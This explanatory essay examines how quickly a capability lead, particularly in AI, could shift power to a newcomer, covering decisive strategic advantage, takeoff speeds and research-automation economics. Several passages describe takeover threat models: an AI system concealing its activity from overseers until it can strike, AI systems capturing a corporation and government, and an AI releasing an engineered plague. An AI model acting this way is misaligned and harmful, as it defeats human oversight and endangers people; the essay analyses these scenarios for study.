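# How Quickly a Sudden Capability Lead Could Shift Power from Incumbents to Newcomers

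## What a capability lead is and when it shifts power

A capability lead is the amount by which one actor's best technology or skill exceeds its nearest rival's. The actor may be a company, a state, a small group of people, or an AI system pursuing its own aims. Most leads change little outside their own field. A company can sell the best phone, or an air force fly the best fighter, without changing who governs. Occasionally a lead unseats an incumbent, an actor that held power or the leading position before the lead opened. The actor that replaces it is a newcomer if it started with little power and gained it through the lead.

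The subject is old, but much of the recent writing on it concerns AI. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that the first project to build a machine far more intelligent than people might dictate the future. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Paul Christiano think this is unlikely. Their dispute is hard to follow without a few definitions, especially when people have different contests in mind.

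### Who is ahead of whom

Companies compete with each other for customers, staff and money. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, an essay on the AI industry, describes a near-consensus among insiders in late 2025 and early 2026 that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had pulled ahead of OpenAI where it mattered, most clearly in coding agents (AI programs that write and run software for their users). The lead made Anthropic a great deal of money, but the company was still subject to courts, tax offices and regulators.

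When states compete, usually illustrated by the United States and China, both sides start with armies. Mateusz, writing in 2025 at the research organisation Convergence Analysis, identifies several claims behind the argument that the US must build very powerful AI before China does. Anyone who accepts the argument has to believe that an AI system could give a superpower command over everyone else, that the US could build one soon enough to justify the expense, that American dominance would be good, and that racing would still be the best option after China reacted. Public debate is mostly about the merits of racing, and people usually assume the other claims.

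A contest between a state and a small group or AI system is stranger, because the challenger starts with almost nothing. Christiano has said that it "wouldn't be crazy" for a major world power to pull ahead in technology and eventually win a war handily, but he doubts that a corporation could do it. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo replies that he imagines a corporation taking over the US government from inside rather than fighting it. It would use lobbying and activism, with better tools than anyone else has, plus some skulduggery. He usually also imagines that AI systems have already taken over the corporation. Small groups have captured large states before, most famously the Spanish conquistadors, so relative size alone doesn't settle who would win.

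Two people can agree on every fact about an AI company's lead and still disagree about whether it threatens anyone, because one is thinking of market share and the other of a coup.

### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom calls the largest kind of lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages sufficient for an actor to "achieve complete world domination". In *Superintelligence 7*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter for an online reading group, Katja Grace (2014) pairs the term with another of his, the singleton, a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems. An actor with a decisive strategic advantage could set up a singleton, but might not. Kokotajlo notes that the actor might be too cautious or too ethical to try, or might try and fail through bad luck.

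This is a far higher bar than market leadership or military superiority. A firm with 90% of its market still needs its customers to pay, its suppliers to deliver and its government to leave it alone. Mateusz points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was more powerful than its opponents by every measure but still failed to get the political outcome it fought for. His more extreme example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal. Its inhabitants, who number between tens and hundreds and have stone-age tools, have met attempts at contact with violence and remain uncontacted.

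The island is weaker evidence than the wars. Any modern navy could take it quickly, but outsiders have little to gain there and do not want to kill its inhabitants. Mateusz grants that factors other than technology matter, and his point is about what an actor can impose by morally acceptable means. But then the size of the lead an actor needs depends on its scruples. Sotala, in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, draws the same conclusion for AI systems. A system that cares only about calculating digits of pi might be willing to destroy civilisation with an engineered plague, provided it could run its own power plants afterwards. A system that values the happiness of living people could not use that method, so it would need subtler and more demanding skills to take control.

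EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* observes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not suffice today. Great capability may also be spread across many actors. Grace imagines an AI program whose copies together outperform the rest of humanity. If different people and firms control the copies, no single actor dominates the world, and she regards this as the usual outcome for new technologies.

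Power can also change hands well short of world domination. A newcomer might take over a single country, or build what the research institute RAND calls a decisive economic advantage, an economic lead that widens through its own feedback until the follower can no longer restore the balance. An argument that nobody will achieve world domination does little to rule out these smaller shifts.

### Four conditions

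For a capability lead to shift power suddenly, a gap has to open between the leader and everyone else, and the leader has to keep it long enough to use it. The leader then has to convert the technical lead into economic, military or political power, and the incumbents have to fail to notice or respond in time. If any of these conditions fails, the incumbents keep their power.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose adherents expect AI systems to take over AI research. In their view, whoever reaches that stage first will see even a small lead grow until nobody can close it. The leader will then design new weapons and defences and use them to disable its rivals with few resources, before they can retaliate. Adherents of the rival "replacement doctrine" expect AI to do much of the work that people do now, but they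 do not expect a lead in AI to produce weapons that let one actor prevail over all others.

A capability lead may not shift power, because the leader can profit from selling or leasing the technology, which closes the gap. Christiano, in a guest contribution to Grace's summary, observes that small groups with a new technology usually do this because it is more useful when deployed more widely. It is harder to predict how authorities would respond. Bostrom thinks they could easily monitor a very large project but might never trace a small one designed to be secret. They might also overlook an open project, for instance if firms and academics resisted the suggestion that their research was dangerous.

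An invented example shows how the conditions combine. Suppose a newcomer has a 70 percent chance of opening a large gap. If it does, it has a 60 percent chance of keeping the gap long enough. If it keeps it, the chance of conversion is 70 percent, and if conversion is under way, the chance that incumbents react too late is 60 percent. Every step is more likely than not. The chance of all four is

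0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.18,

so the newcomer fails more than four times in five.

But multiplying these probabilities can understate the chance that power shifts, because the probabilities of the later steps depend on the size of the lead. If the lead is so large that keeping it, converting it into power and outrunning the response are each 95 percent likely, all three together are about 86 percent likely, and the overall chance depends mostly on whether such a lead arises at all. The chance is also higher if several newcomers try, since only one has to succeed.

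### How to measure a lead

A clock-time lead is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current position. An idea lead is the number of useful discoveries the leader has and the follower lacks. The same idea lead can mean different clock-time leads, depending on how fast the follower makes discoveries. A follower that lacks twenty discoveries is two years behind if it makes ten a year, and about ten weeks behind if it makes a hundred. Kokotajlo withdrew one of his arguments, built on a model of hoarded ideas, after noticing that he had confused the two measures.

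A third measure is the ratio of output, or how many times more the leader can produce than a rival with the same resources. Christiano uses it to argue that a small group would need a very large lead. In his contribution to Grace's page, he estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. That would make its budget worth ten trillion dollars, which he calls a modest fraction of world output. With a 1,000-fold rise, the team would still be smaller than the world's militaries.

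One reader objected in the discussion below that a newcomer need not outproduce the world, because it could aim at a narrower target, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or steal what others make. Christiano replied that theft works only for someone who is better at it than everyone else, and that a firm that came to dominate the economy would be more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to get away with seizing other people's. The reader is right that total output overstates what a takeover requires. Christiano's reply addresses how incumbents would respond, and it assumes that they still have the stronger force when they decide to act.

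The kind of lead matters as much as its size. Copying can create or close a lead in knowledge, so a stolen file or an engineer who changes jobs may end it. A lead in machines, factories and weapons has to be built, so even a follower who knows exactly how the leader did it needs steel, energy and years to catch up.

### Fast and slow takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. Bostrom calls it fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. The length matters because rivals a few months behind at the start may still be at human level when a fast takeoff ends. In a slow takeoff, they have time to copy, buy or regulate the leader.

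Bostrom models the speed with a simple ratio, which *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group, sets out:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Takeoff can speed up sharply after what Bostrom calls the crossover, the point when most of the effort starts to come from the system itself. The reading group gives the example of Google making its search engine 10 percent faster when its staff spend 0.5 percent of their working hours searching. The staff save 0.05 percent of their time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast, a difference nobody would notice. If Google's products did nearly all the work of its staff, the same improvement would speed up the company by almost 10 percent, and work on the next improvement would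 start at that faster pace.

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, uses "slow" differently. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year. At 3 percent a year, close to the recent rate, doubling takes about 23 years. Christiano's slow takeoff would thus be the fastest economic growth in history, and it could be over within Bostrom's "moderate" range. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues, with some justification, that people hear "slow" and conclude that powerful AI is a long way off. It suggests "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", instead.

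### One project or many

Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky think a single project could pull far ahead. Bostrom argues that if progress accelerates steeply enough, a second project that begins its takeoff shortly after the first may still be far inferior when the first reaches superintelligence. Yudkowsky adds that abilities often have thresholds. In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, he argues that an AI system that can hide only 95 percent of what it is doing has reason to wait, but has reason to strike once it can hide everything, so a small improvement in the system produces a very large change in the world.

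Hanson, whose debate with Yudkowsky on the question was later published as a book, expects progress to be broad and shared. He thinks intelligence consists of many separate skills, which many teams improve and sell to one another, so one team has no obvious way to outrun the rest. Grace quotes him as saying that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw a choice of overall design make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices. His testimony is useful, but that work ended in the 1990s, well before today's large neural networks.

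Christiano argues that somebody will build a slightly worse version of a technology before the best version, because the worse one is easier to build. He expects the worse version to have already transformed the world's economy and armies by the time the best one arrives, so the leader would face rivals almost as well equipped as itself.

Yudkowsky accepts that precursors always exist but denies that they must have much impact. His example is chimpanzees, which have most of the human brain's machinery but far less than a tenth of humans' effect on the planet. Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas engineers do try to make AI useful and will collect the gains along the way. Yudkowsky calls this an argument from ignorance because it gives a reason AI might develop more smoothly than human intelligence did but doesn't explain why it will. His objection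 is the stronger argument here, but it shows only that a sudden jump is possible.

The two views differ on how much warning incumbents would get. If Christiano is right, the world will look strange for years before anyone could seize it, giving incumbents good reason to pay attention. Yudkowsky expects economic growth to stay near its ordinary rate until an AI system kills everyone. He also doubts that even visible trouble would lead to sensible action, citing the slow official response to Covid.

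Views within each camp vary more than the labels suggest. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Sotala argues that an AI system could win without a fast takeoff, since attack is often easier than defence and a modest edge in a single field such as biological warfare might be enough. Christiano thinks a very rapid jump in capability is improbable, but he agrees with Bostrom on the point that matters most for incumbents, which is that such a jump could well give one actor a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise.

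## How fast a gap can open

A gap between a leader and everyone else can open when the leader makes a jump that nobody else makes. It can also open when the leader stays the same few months ahead while progress speeds up for everyone, so that those months contain more and more progress. This second kind of gap is easier to overlook because the followers seem to be keeping up.

### A constant lag

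If capability grows at a rate g and the follower is T years behind, the leader's capability exceeds the follower's by a ratio of

e^(gT),

where e is about 2.718. The same ratio is 2 raised to the number of doublings that fit into the lag, which is easier to work out in one's head.

Software efficiency is the amount of AI work a developer gets from a given amount of computing. If it doubles every six months, a developer six months behind the leader gets half as much work from the same chips. If it doubles every two months, the same lag contains three doublings, so the leader gets 8 times as much. If it doubles every month, the leader gets 64 times as much.

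| Software efficiency doubles every | Three-month lag | Six-month lag | Twelve-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| six months | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| two months | 2.8 | 8 | 64 |
| one month | 8 | 64 | 4,096 |

A follower in the bottom row may have made no mistakes. It makes each discovery the same number of months after the leader as it did when progress was slow. Christiano estimates that a billion-dollar team would need a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the world, which is a little over 13 doublings. If productivity doubles every six months, the team would need to be more than six and a half years ahead. If it doubles every month, a lead of a little over 13 months would be enough.

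These ratios measure only software efficiency. A developer with 64 times the efficiency of a rival can run 64 times as many copies of a system on the same chips, but a rival with 64 times as many chips would draw level. That efficiency lead also does not give the developer 64 times the money or military strength. The formula assumes a constant lag, but followers may copy the leader, and developers at the AI frontier sometimes overtake one another.

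Bostrom compiled a table of races for strategic technologies, and Katja Grace's summary of his chapter puts the typical gap between the leading project and the next at a few months to a few years. The gaps between some famous rival tests and launches in the Cold War fall in the same range.

| Technology | First | Second | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
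| Fusion bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Intercontinental missile | Soviet Union, August 1957 | United States, November 1958 | 15 months |

How far the Soviet Union lagged behind the United States in building a fusion bomb depends on which device one counts. The Soviet device of 1953 was a cruder design than the American one, and the Soviet Union did not test a two-stage bomb of the modern kind until November 1955, three years after the United States.

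Rockets and bombs were improving quickly in those years, but far more slowly than doubling every month. If they had doubled monthly, the four-month lag in satellites would have been a 16-fold gap, and the 15-month lag in missiles a gap of more than 30,000-fold. The historical record is therefore good evidence of how long followers take, but not of how far behind they would be in a much faster race.

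### Jumps in past technologies

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (AI Impacts, 2015, last substantially revised in 2020) is the fullest survey of jumps. It extends the earlier trend in measures such as the speed of crossing the Atlantic or the height of the tallest building, then calculates how many years ahead of that trend each new record arrived.

Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new machine now reaches 800. At the old rate, the extra 200 units would have taken 100 years. They took five, so the machine is 95 years early. AI Impacts called a jump substantial if it was worth at least ten years of earlier progress, large if it was worth at least a hundred, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly did not belong to it.

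AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found at least one substantial jump in 20 of them and a large one in 15. Many of these jumps were in trends so irregular that a jump equal to a century of earlier progress might mean little. Only 12 trends had a jump that was both large and robust, and ten events account for all of those jumps.

Even this probably overstates how common jumps are, because AI Impacts searched where people had suggested jumps might be. It describes its figures as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately examined 50 technologies and counted 12 big jumps. It guessed that about four would prove large and robust after closer study, and said even four might be too many.

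The ten events listed in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) are the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the first intercontinental missile, and a ceramic that loses all electrical resistance at a much higher temperature than earlier superconductors.

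Several of these jumps changed very little. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently never filled its cargo holds, and lost money for years. The Paris Gun threw shells 25 miles into the air when the previous known record was about one mile, but the shells were small and the gun could not reliably hit anything smaller than a city. Grace suspects that engineers could have built such a gun earlier but had no reason to.

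This fits a pattern in the wider set, which includes smaller and less clear jumps. Trends in a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, had 4.6 jumps each on average, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. A record is fairly easy to break by a huge margin if nobody else was trying hard to break it, and such a lead is unlikely to displace an incumbent.

Before nuclear weapons, explosives took about a thousand years to go from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first atomic bombs had about 4,500 times the power of TNT, which AI Impacts counts as some 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. It found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, but cost hardly mattered to a government that could now destroy a city with one aircraft. A jump in a single feature can therefore shift power if that feature matters enough.

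Thresholds explain several of the other jumps. Aircraft improved steadily after 1903, but they could not affect the transatlantic speed record until one could fly the roughly 1,600 miles without landing. When Alcock and Brown did so in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Intercontinental missiles are an even clearer example, because a missile that coasts unpowered for most of its flight must travel at around 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The first one to cross was therefore bound to be far faster than any aeroplane. Grace points out that someone who followed the progress of rockets, instead of the record for crossing the ocean, could have predicted this.

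Jumps also tend to coincide with faster growth. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the new ceramic appeared in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace calls this pattern across the trends a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, an actor that makes a jump may also be the first to benefit from the faster progress that follows, and each month of its lead would then represent more progress than before.

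The survey includes only two trends in AI, and neither jumped ahead by even ten years of progress at its earlier rate. The ratings of the best chess programs rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, which won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and set off the boom in neural networks, was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend, although that trend was based on just two years of results.

Before the survey was complete, AI Impacts had verified only about five large jumps and thought the default chance of one in any given technology was quite low. It found the arguments that human-level AI would be an exception "uncompelling, but not decisively so". In 2020, Grace wrote that large jumps had turned out to be more common than she used to think.

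### Whether a worse version comes first

The history of flight supports both Christiano's claim that a worse version usually comes first and Yudkowsky's reply that it may have little impact until it crosses a threshold. As Christiano would predict, there were 16 years of worse aeroplanes, and armies used them heavily in the First World War. But they couldn't carry anything non-stop across the Atlantic, and then quite suddenly aeroplanes could do it much better than ships. Progress that looked gradual to someone interested in aircraft might have looked like a jump to the owner of an ocean liner.

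The atomic bomb is a harder case for Christiano's argument. A fission bomb needs a critical mass of material to sustain a chain reaction, so nobody could build a bomb one-hundredth as good and sell it while working on a better one. By the time physicists understood that the bomb was possible, it was already worth a huge effort. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before.

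Jumps were rare, though, in measures close to what buyers want. AI Impacts had six measures of how well a product does its job, such as how much cotton a worker can clean in a day. Across all six there were only two jumps, both smaller than a century of progress. Six trends are not many, but the result is what we would expect from Christiano's argument that when many people are trying to improve the same thing, they will already have found most of the easy gains.

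AI today looks more like cotton gins than atomic bombs in this respect. Developers sell each new system soon after they build it, and rivals work on the same tasks with similar methods, so a jump in general usefulness is unlikely. This reasoning applies much less to abilities that can't be sold in partial form. Yudkowsky's example is an AI system's ability to hide everything it does instead of nearly everything. An incumbent could watch smooth progress on every commercial benchmark without learning how close such an ability was.

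### When AI systems do the research

A steady lead becomes far more valuable if AI systems start to do the research that improves AI. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists the same idea among the arguments for racing to build powerful AI.

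Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that progress might slow down even if machines did all the research, because discoveries get harder to find. Economists have found that steady progress takes an ever-growing research effort in industries from farming to semiconductors.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether better software could overcome this without more chips. Better software lets a developer run more and better AI researchers on the computers it already owns, but each further improvement takes more work. The outcome depends on the returns to software research, usually written r, which is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort ever spent on it doubles.

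Suppose AI systems do all the research, their combined output grows in proportion to software efficiency, and r is 2. Each doubling of software efficiency then takes 1.41 times as much research as the one before. But the AI workforce is also twice as productive, so each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long (1.41 / 2). If the first doubling takes six months, the second takes a little over four and the third takes three.

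If r is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much research as the last, but the workforce is only twice as productive. The doublings then take six, twelve and twenty-four months, so progress slows. Each doubling comes faster than the last only if r is greater than 1.

If a second developer follows the faster path six months behind the first, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2 when it completes its first doubling. The leader completes its seventh doubling in less than 19 months, when the follower is partway through its third. The leader is then between 16 and 32 times ahead, even though both developers have followed the same curve. This is how Bostrom's second project can start soon after the first and still end up hopelessly behind.

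Eth and Davidson conclude from past rates of improvement in AI algorithms that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, build a model with three further quantities. The first is the initial speed-up when AI takes over the research. The second is the penalty for having many researchers work in parallel, since a thousand of them will not finish a project a thousand times as fast as one. The third is how much software can improve before it gets as much as possible out of the same chips.

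The distance to the limit could decide the contest between a leader and its rivals. If the limit is close, the leader soon reaches it and the others catch up, so the gap is large only for a while. If it is many doublings away, the leader may have time to use its advantage before its rivals catch up. Davidson and Houlden's paper and Eth and Davidson's paper both draw heavily on the same earlier estimates of research returns, so together they provide less evidence than two independent papers would.

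### Computing power and experiments

AI systems that do research need computing power both to run and to train trial systems that show which ideas work. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90 percent of the computing that OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went into such experiments, and 10 percent into the final training of its products. If a developer suddenly had a thousand times as many AI researchers but no more chips, most of them would have to wait to run their experiments.

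How much this would slow them down depends on whether better thinking can replace experiments. Economists have tried to estimate this from how AI companies responded when the relative cost of staff and computing changed, but the results were inconclusive. Eth and Davidson accept that experiments are expensive and that training a new system from scratch takes months. They believe there are ways around both obstacles, since better algorithms have made experiments and training runs cheaper and could continue to.

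A more awkward possibility is that good algorithms need large computers to be any use. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and others, who found that algorithmic progress in the main phase of training ran at about 2.5-fold a year for the largest systems but only 1.5-fold for small ones. They illustrate the problem with a deliberately extreme formula,

C = min(A, T) × T,

where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing used in training. With 100 units of computing, better algorithms help until their quality reaches 100, and after that they do nothing at all until more chips arrive. In such a world, a brilliant newcomer could not get far ahead without a great many machines. But the pattern may have a more innocent explanation. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit huge computers because huge computers were what they had, and they might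 find others if chips ran short.

AI may also be good at only part of the work. Suppose a developer splits its computing equally between two necessary processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process comes to need no computing at all, overall efficiency only doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect spurts more in work whose results are easy to check, such as making trained systems run more efficiently, than in designing entirely new kinds of system. Some of these improvements also have low limits. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency.

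A follower that gets the same spurt six months later closes most of the gap the spurt opened. A spurt would therefore threaten those in power only if it were very large or the leader acted very quickly.

Rapid progress may also be limited to certain skills. An AI system could become superb at improving its own algorithms, and perhaps at mathematics and programming, while improving slowly at tasks whose results take years to judge. Its developer would then have an enormous lead in AI research without a comparable lead in running an economy or planning a war. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They add that it might lead to faster progress in other areas, for example if a narrow system discovered how to make AI learn from far fewer examples.

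### The position in late 2026

Cunningham and colleagues also try to estimate whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if developers hired no more people and bought no more chips. It would if the product of three numbers exceeded 1:

return to research × research gained from capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1.

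They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They put the third number at about 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many tests. The middle number therefore has to exceed 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index has to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had raised its research productivity by that much.

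The best available evidence suggests that engineers' productivity gains from AI fell short of 15 percent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. In 2026, Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Compounded over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 percent a point, while 15 percent a point would have required a gain of more than ninefold.

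Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A gain in staff productivity also raises research output by a smaller factor, because research needs computing as well.

But the gap between 9 and 15 percent offers limited reassurance, because estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate of tenfold a year for the whole process of building a system. Using tenfold instead of threefold, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, which is below 9. The threshold could just as plausibly be higher than 15 percent. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing that went to its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort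 is now growing much faster than threefold a year, each unit of effort is producing less progress and the threshold is higher.

The average also hides any recent change. In an invented example, the first ten points on the index make staff 1.5 times as productive, and the next six raise that to 4 times. The average is still 9 percent a point, but each of the last six points adds almost 18 percent. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

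Other measurements show that AI systems are contributing more to research, but they don't establish how much faster research is going. Anthropic compared its models' choices about what to do next in a research project with those of its human researchers. Models from 2025 made the better choice about half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026. The company's engineers also merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though more code does not necessarily mean more discoveries. On tests of AI research, recent models usually beat people who have between 8 and 40 hours to optimise a program, but they still fail at most of the complicated debugging.

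Forecasters also disagree. In an August 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that the growth rate of effective computing, which combines chips and algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good forecasting record, gave 8 percent. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Clark's forecast is compatible with those in the study, because a system might build its successor no faster than people would.

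Cunningham and colleagues expect that if an acceleration began, small differences in skill between developers could lead to large differences in capability and power. So far, the disadvantage of being behind is modest. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a developer six months behind is at a disadvantage of about 1.7 to 1. If they improve tenfold a year, the disadvantage is about 3.2 to 1. The developer who is behind could still make up the difference with a few times as many chips.

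## Leads that consist of knowledge

A developer that gets more work out of the same chips than its rivals is ahead in knowledge, and its rivals can catch up by learning what it knows. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued that one project might keep such a lead long enough to dominate the world, even if AI improved gradually and many companies shared in the progress. He later withdrew a central step in this argument, which changes its conclusion.

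### The comparison with the Industrial Revolution

Kokotajlo began with Christiano's remark that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Many people find the comparison reassuring because several countries industrialised together, copied and traded with one another, and kept each other in check, so none conquered the world. Kokotajlo thought that even such a future had at least a 30 percent chance of giving a single AI project or AI system a decisive strategic advantage.

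He began by claiming that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. His examples included warships that made older fleets obsolete and fighter planes that, he said, would keep beating opponents 30 years older until they ran out of ammunition. He also imagined the Germany of 1939 arriving intact in 1910. A reader objected that its army would soon have run out of fuel, because the economy of 1910 could not have supplied enough. He first replied that Germany would have conquered western Europe before then, but later allowed that the reader might be right. The example also sends Germany's tanks and aircraft back in time, along with the knowledge of how to make them. A country that had only the blueprints in 1910 would have had to build everything first.

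If a 30-year lead was enough in the industrial era, a 3-year lead should be enough if progress becomes 10 times faster, and a lead of 0.3 years, or just under four months, if it becomes 100 times faster. Leads of this length are common. Kokotajlo thought a year between the first and second projects was normal in technology, especially when the projects had enormous budgets.

He then explained how a leader could stay ahead without making more discoveries than everyone else combined. In his toy model, each project discovers ideas and either publishes them for everyone to use or keeps them for itself. Suppose the rest of the world publishes 1,000 ideas a year, while the leading project finds 60, its nearest rival finds 50, and each keeps its own ideas private. After five years the leader has 5,300 ideas to work with and the rival has 5,250. The leader has the most ideas despite making under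 6 percent of the discoveries, and its advantage grows by ten ideas a year. If projects with more ideas also discover new ones faster, the gap grows by more each year.

A project that keeps its ideas secret still needs funding. Kokotajlo thought investors, a rich parent company or a government could provide it for about five years, as DeepMind's parent had done while DeepMind lost, by his account, about a billion dollars a year. Critics replied that this gets harder in a booming economy, because a funder rich enough to support the leading project one year might be poor three years later compared with firms that had sold their technology and reinvested. Kokotajlo accepted much of this, but pointed out that a government could tax the whole booming economy and spend the money on a secret project. A company might also sell the use of its ideas without revealing them, as Google does with its search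 engine.

Rivals could also unite and stop publishing. Kokotajlo expected such a coalition to be hard to form because he thought AI research depended on rare, gifted people talking face to face. A coalition spanning much of the world would also have many members who might sell its secrets, while the leading project would only have to watch its own staff.

### Where the argument fails

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo explains his mistake. His toy model shows the leader's hoard of ideas growing, but his comparison with the Industrial Revolution requires a lead in clock time. If research speeds up and the follower gains 500 ideas a year instead of 50, a hoard of 100 ideas gives a lead of about ten weeks instead of two years. The leader with 5,300 ideas is only 17 days ahead, because it has 50 extra ideas and its rival gains 1,050 a year.

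Suppose first that every project keeps all its ideas secret and discovers new ones in proportion to those it already has. The leader has 200 ideas, the follower has 100, and both double their stock every year. Three years later they have 1,600 and 800. The leader is now ahead by 800 ideas instead of 100, but the follower is still one year behind. Kokotajlo compares them to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them increases, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first.

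Now suppose the leader finds only 10 percent of its new ideas in-house and gets the rest from public discoveries. In the car comparison, a strong wind now provides 90 percent of the first car's acceleration and pushes the second car just as hard. The distance between the cars still grows a little, but the time between them shrinks sharply.

The leader has 100 hoarded ideas when research speeds up and its follower starts to gain 500 public ideas a year. Each year the leader gains the same 500 plus about 56 of its own. To be two years ahead again, it needs a hoard of 1,000 ideas, and at 56 a year it would take about 16 years to collect the other 900. Kokotajlo concludes that for a project that makes only a small fraction of the world's progress, keeping a three-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years would have been in the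 20th century.

### A leader that does much of the research

The correction matters less for a leader that makes a large share of all discoveries. Kokotajlo still thinks that doing 30 percent of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give one corporation a decisive strategic advantage.

A small extension of his model shows what such a share is worth. Suppose the leader makes a fixed share s of all discoveries and hoards them, while everyone else publishes everything. The follower then gets only the remaining 1 − s. If the world's stock of ideas keeps doubling at a steady pace, the leader ends up with

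1 / (1 − s)

times as many ideas as the follower. The clock-time lead is the time the follower needs to grow by that ratio.

| Leader's share of discoveries | Leader's ideas relative to follower's | Lead if ideas double every year | Lead if ideas double every three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 8 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 30% | 1.4 times | 6 months | 7 weeks |
| 50% | 2 times | 12 months | 3 months |
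| 90% | 10 times | 40 months | 10 months |

Faster research shortens the lead in time but doesn't change the ratio of ideas. With a 30 percent share, the leader has 1.4 times as many ideas as its follower, which seems too small an advantage for world domination. Kokotajlo could still be right if the hoarded ideas were unusually powerful, or if the leader's share rose steeply because its own AI systems took over the research.

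It is also unclear which measure of a lead determines an actor's power. When a reader suggested the number of ideas, Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and called his own model "a bit janky". He had assumed that power depends on the length of the lead in clock time, and that the lead required would shrink as progress sped up. He had no historical data on whether it has shrunk, but said he would like to see some.

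Both measures probably matter. If 100 secret ideas let their owner break into any rival's computers, the owner can do it today whether the rival is two years or ten weeks from learning how. But ten weeks may be too short for a plan that also requires building factories or winning over an army. It also matters how concentrated the ideas are, since a hundred advances in computer intrusion could be more dangerous than a hundred spread across all of science.

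### How knowledge gets out

Rivals can learn a hoarded idea by hiring the people who know it, spying on them, stealing their files or studying the product. The toy model leaves out these routes and assumes the idea stays secret until someone else discovers it independently.

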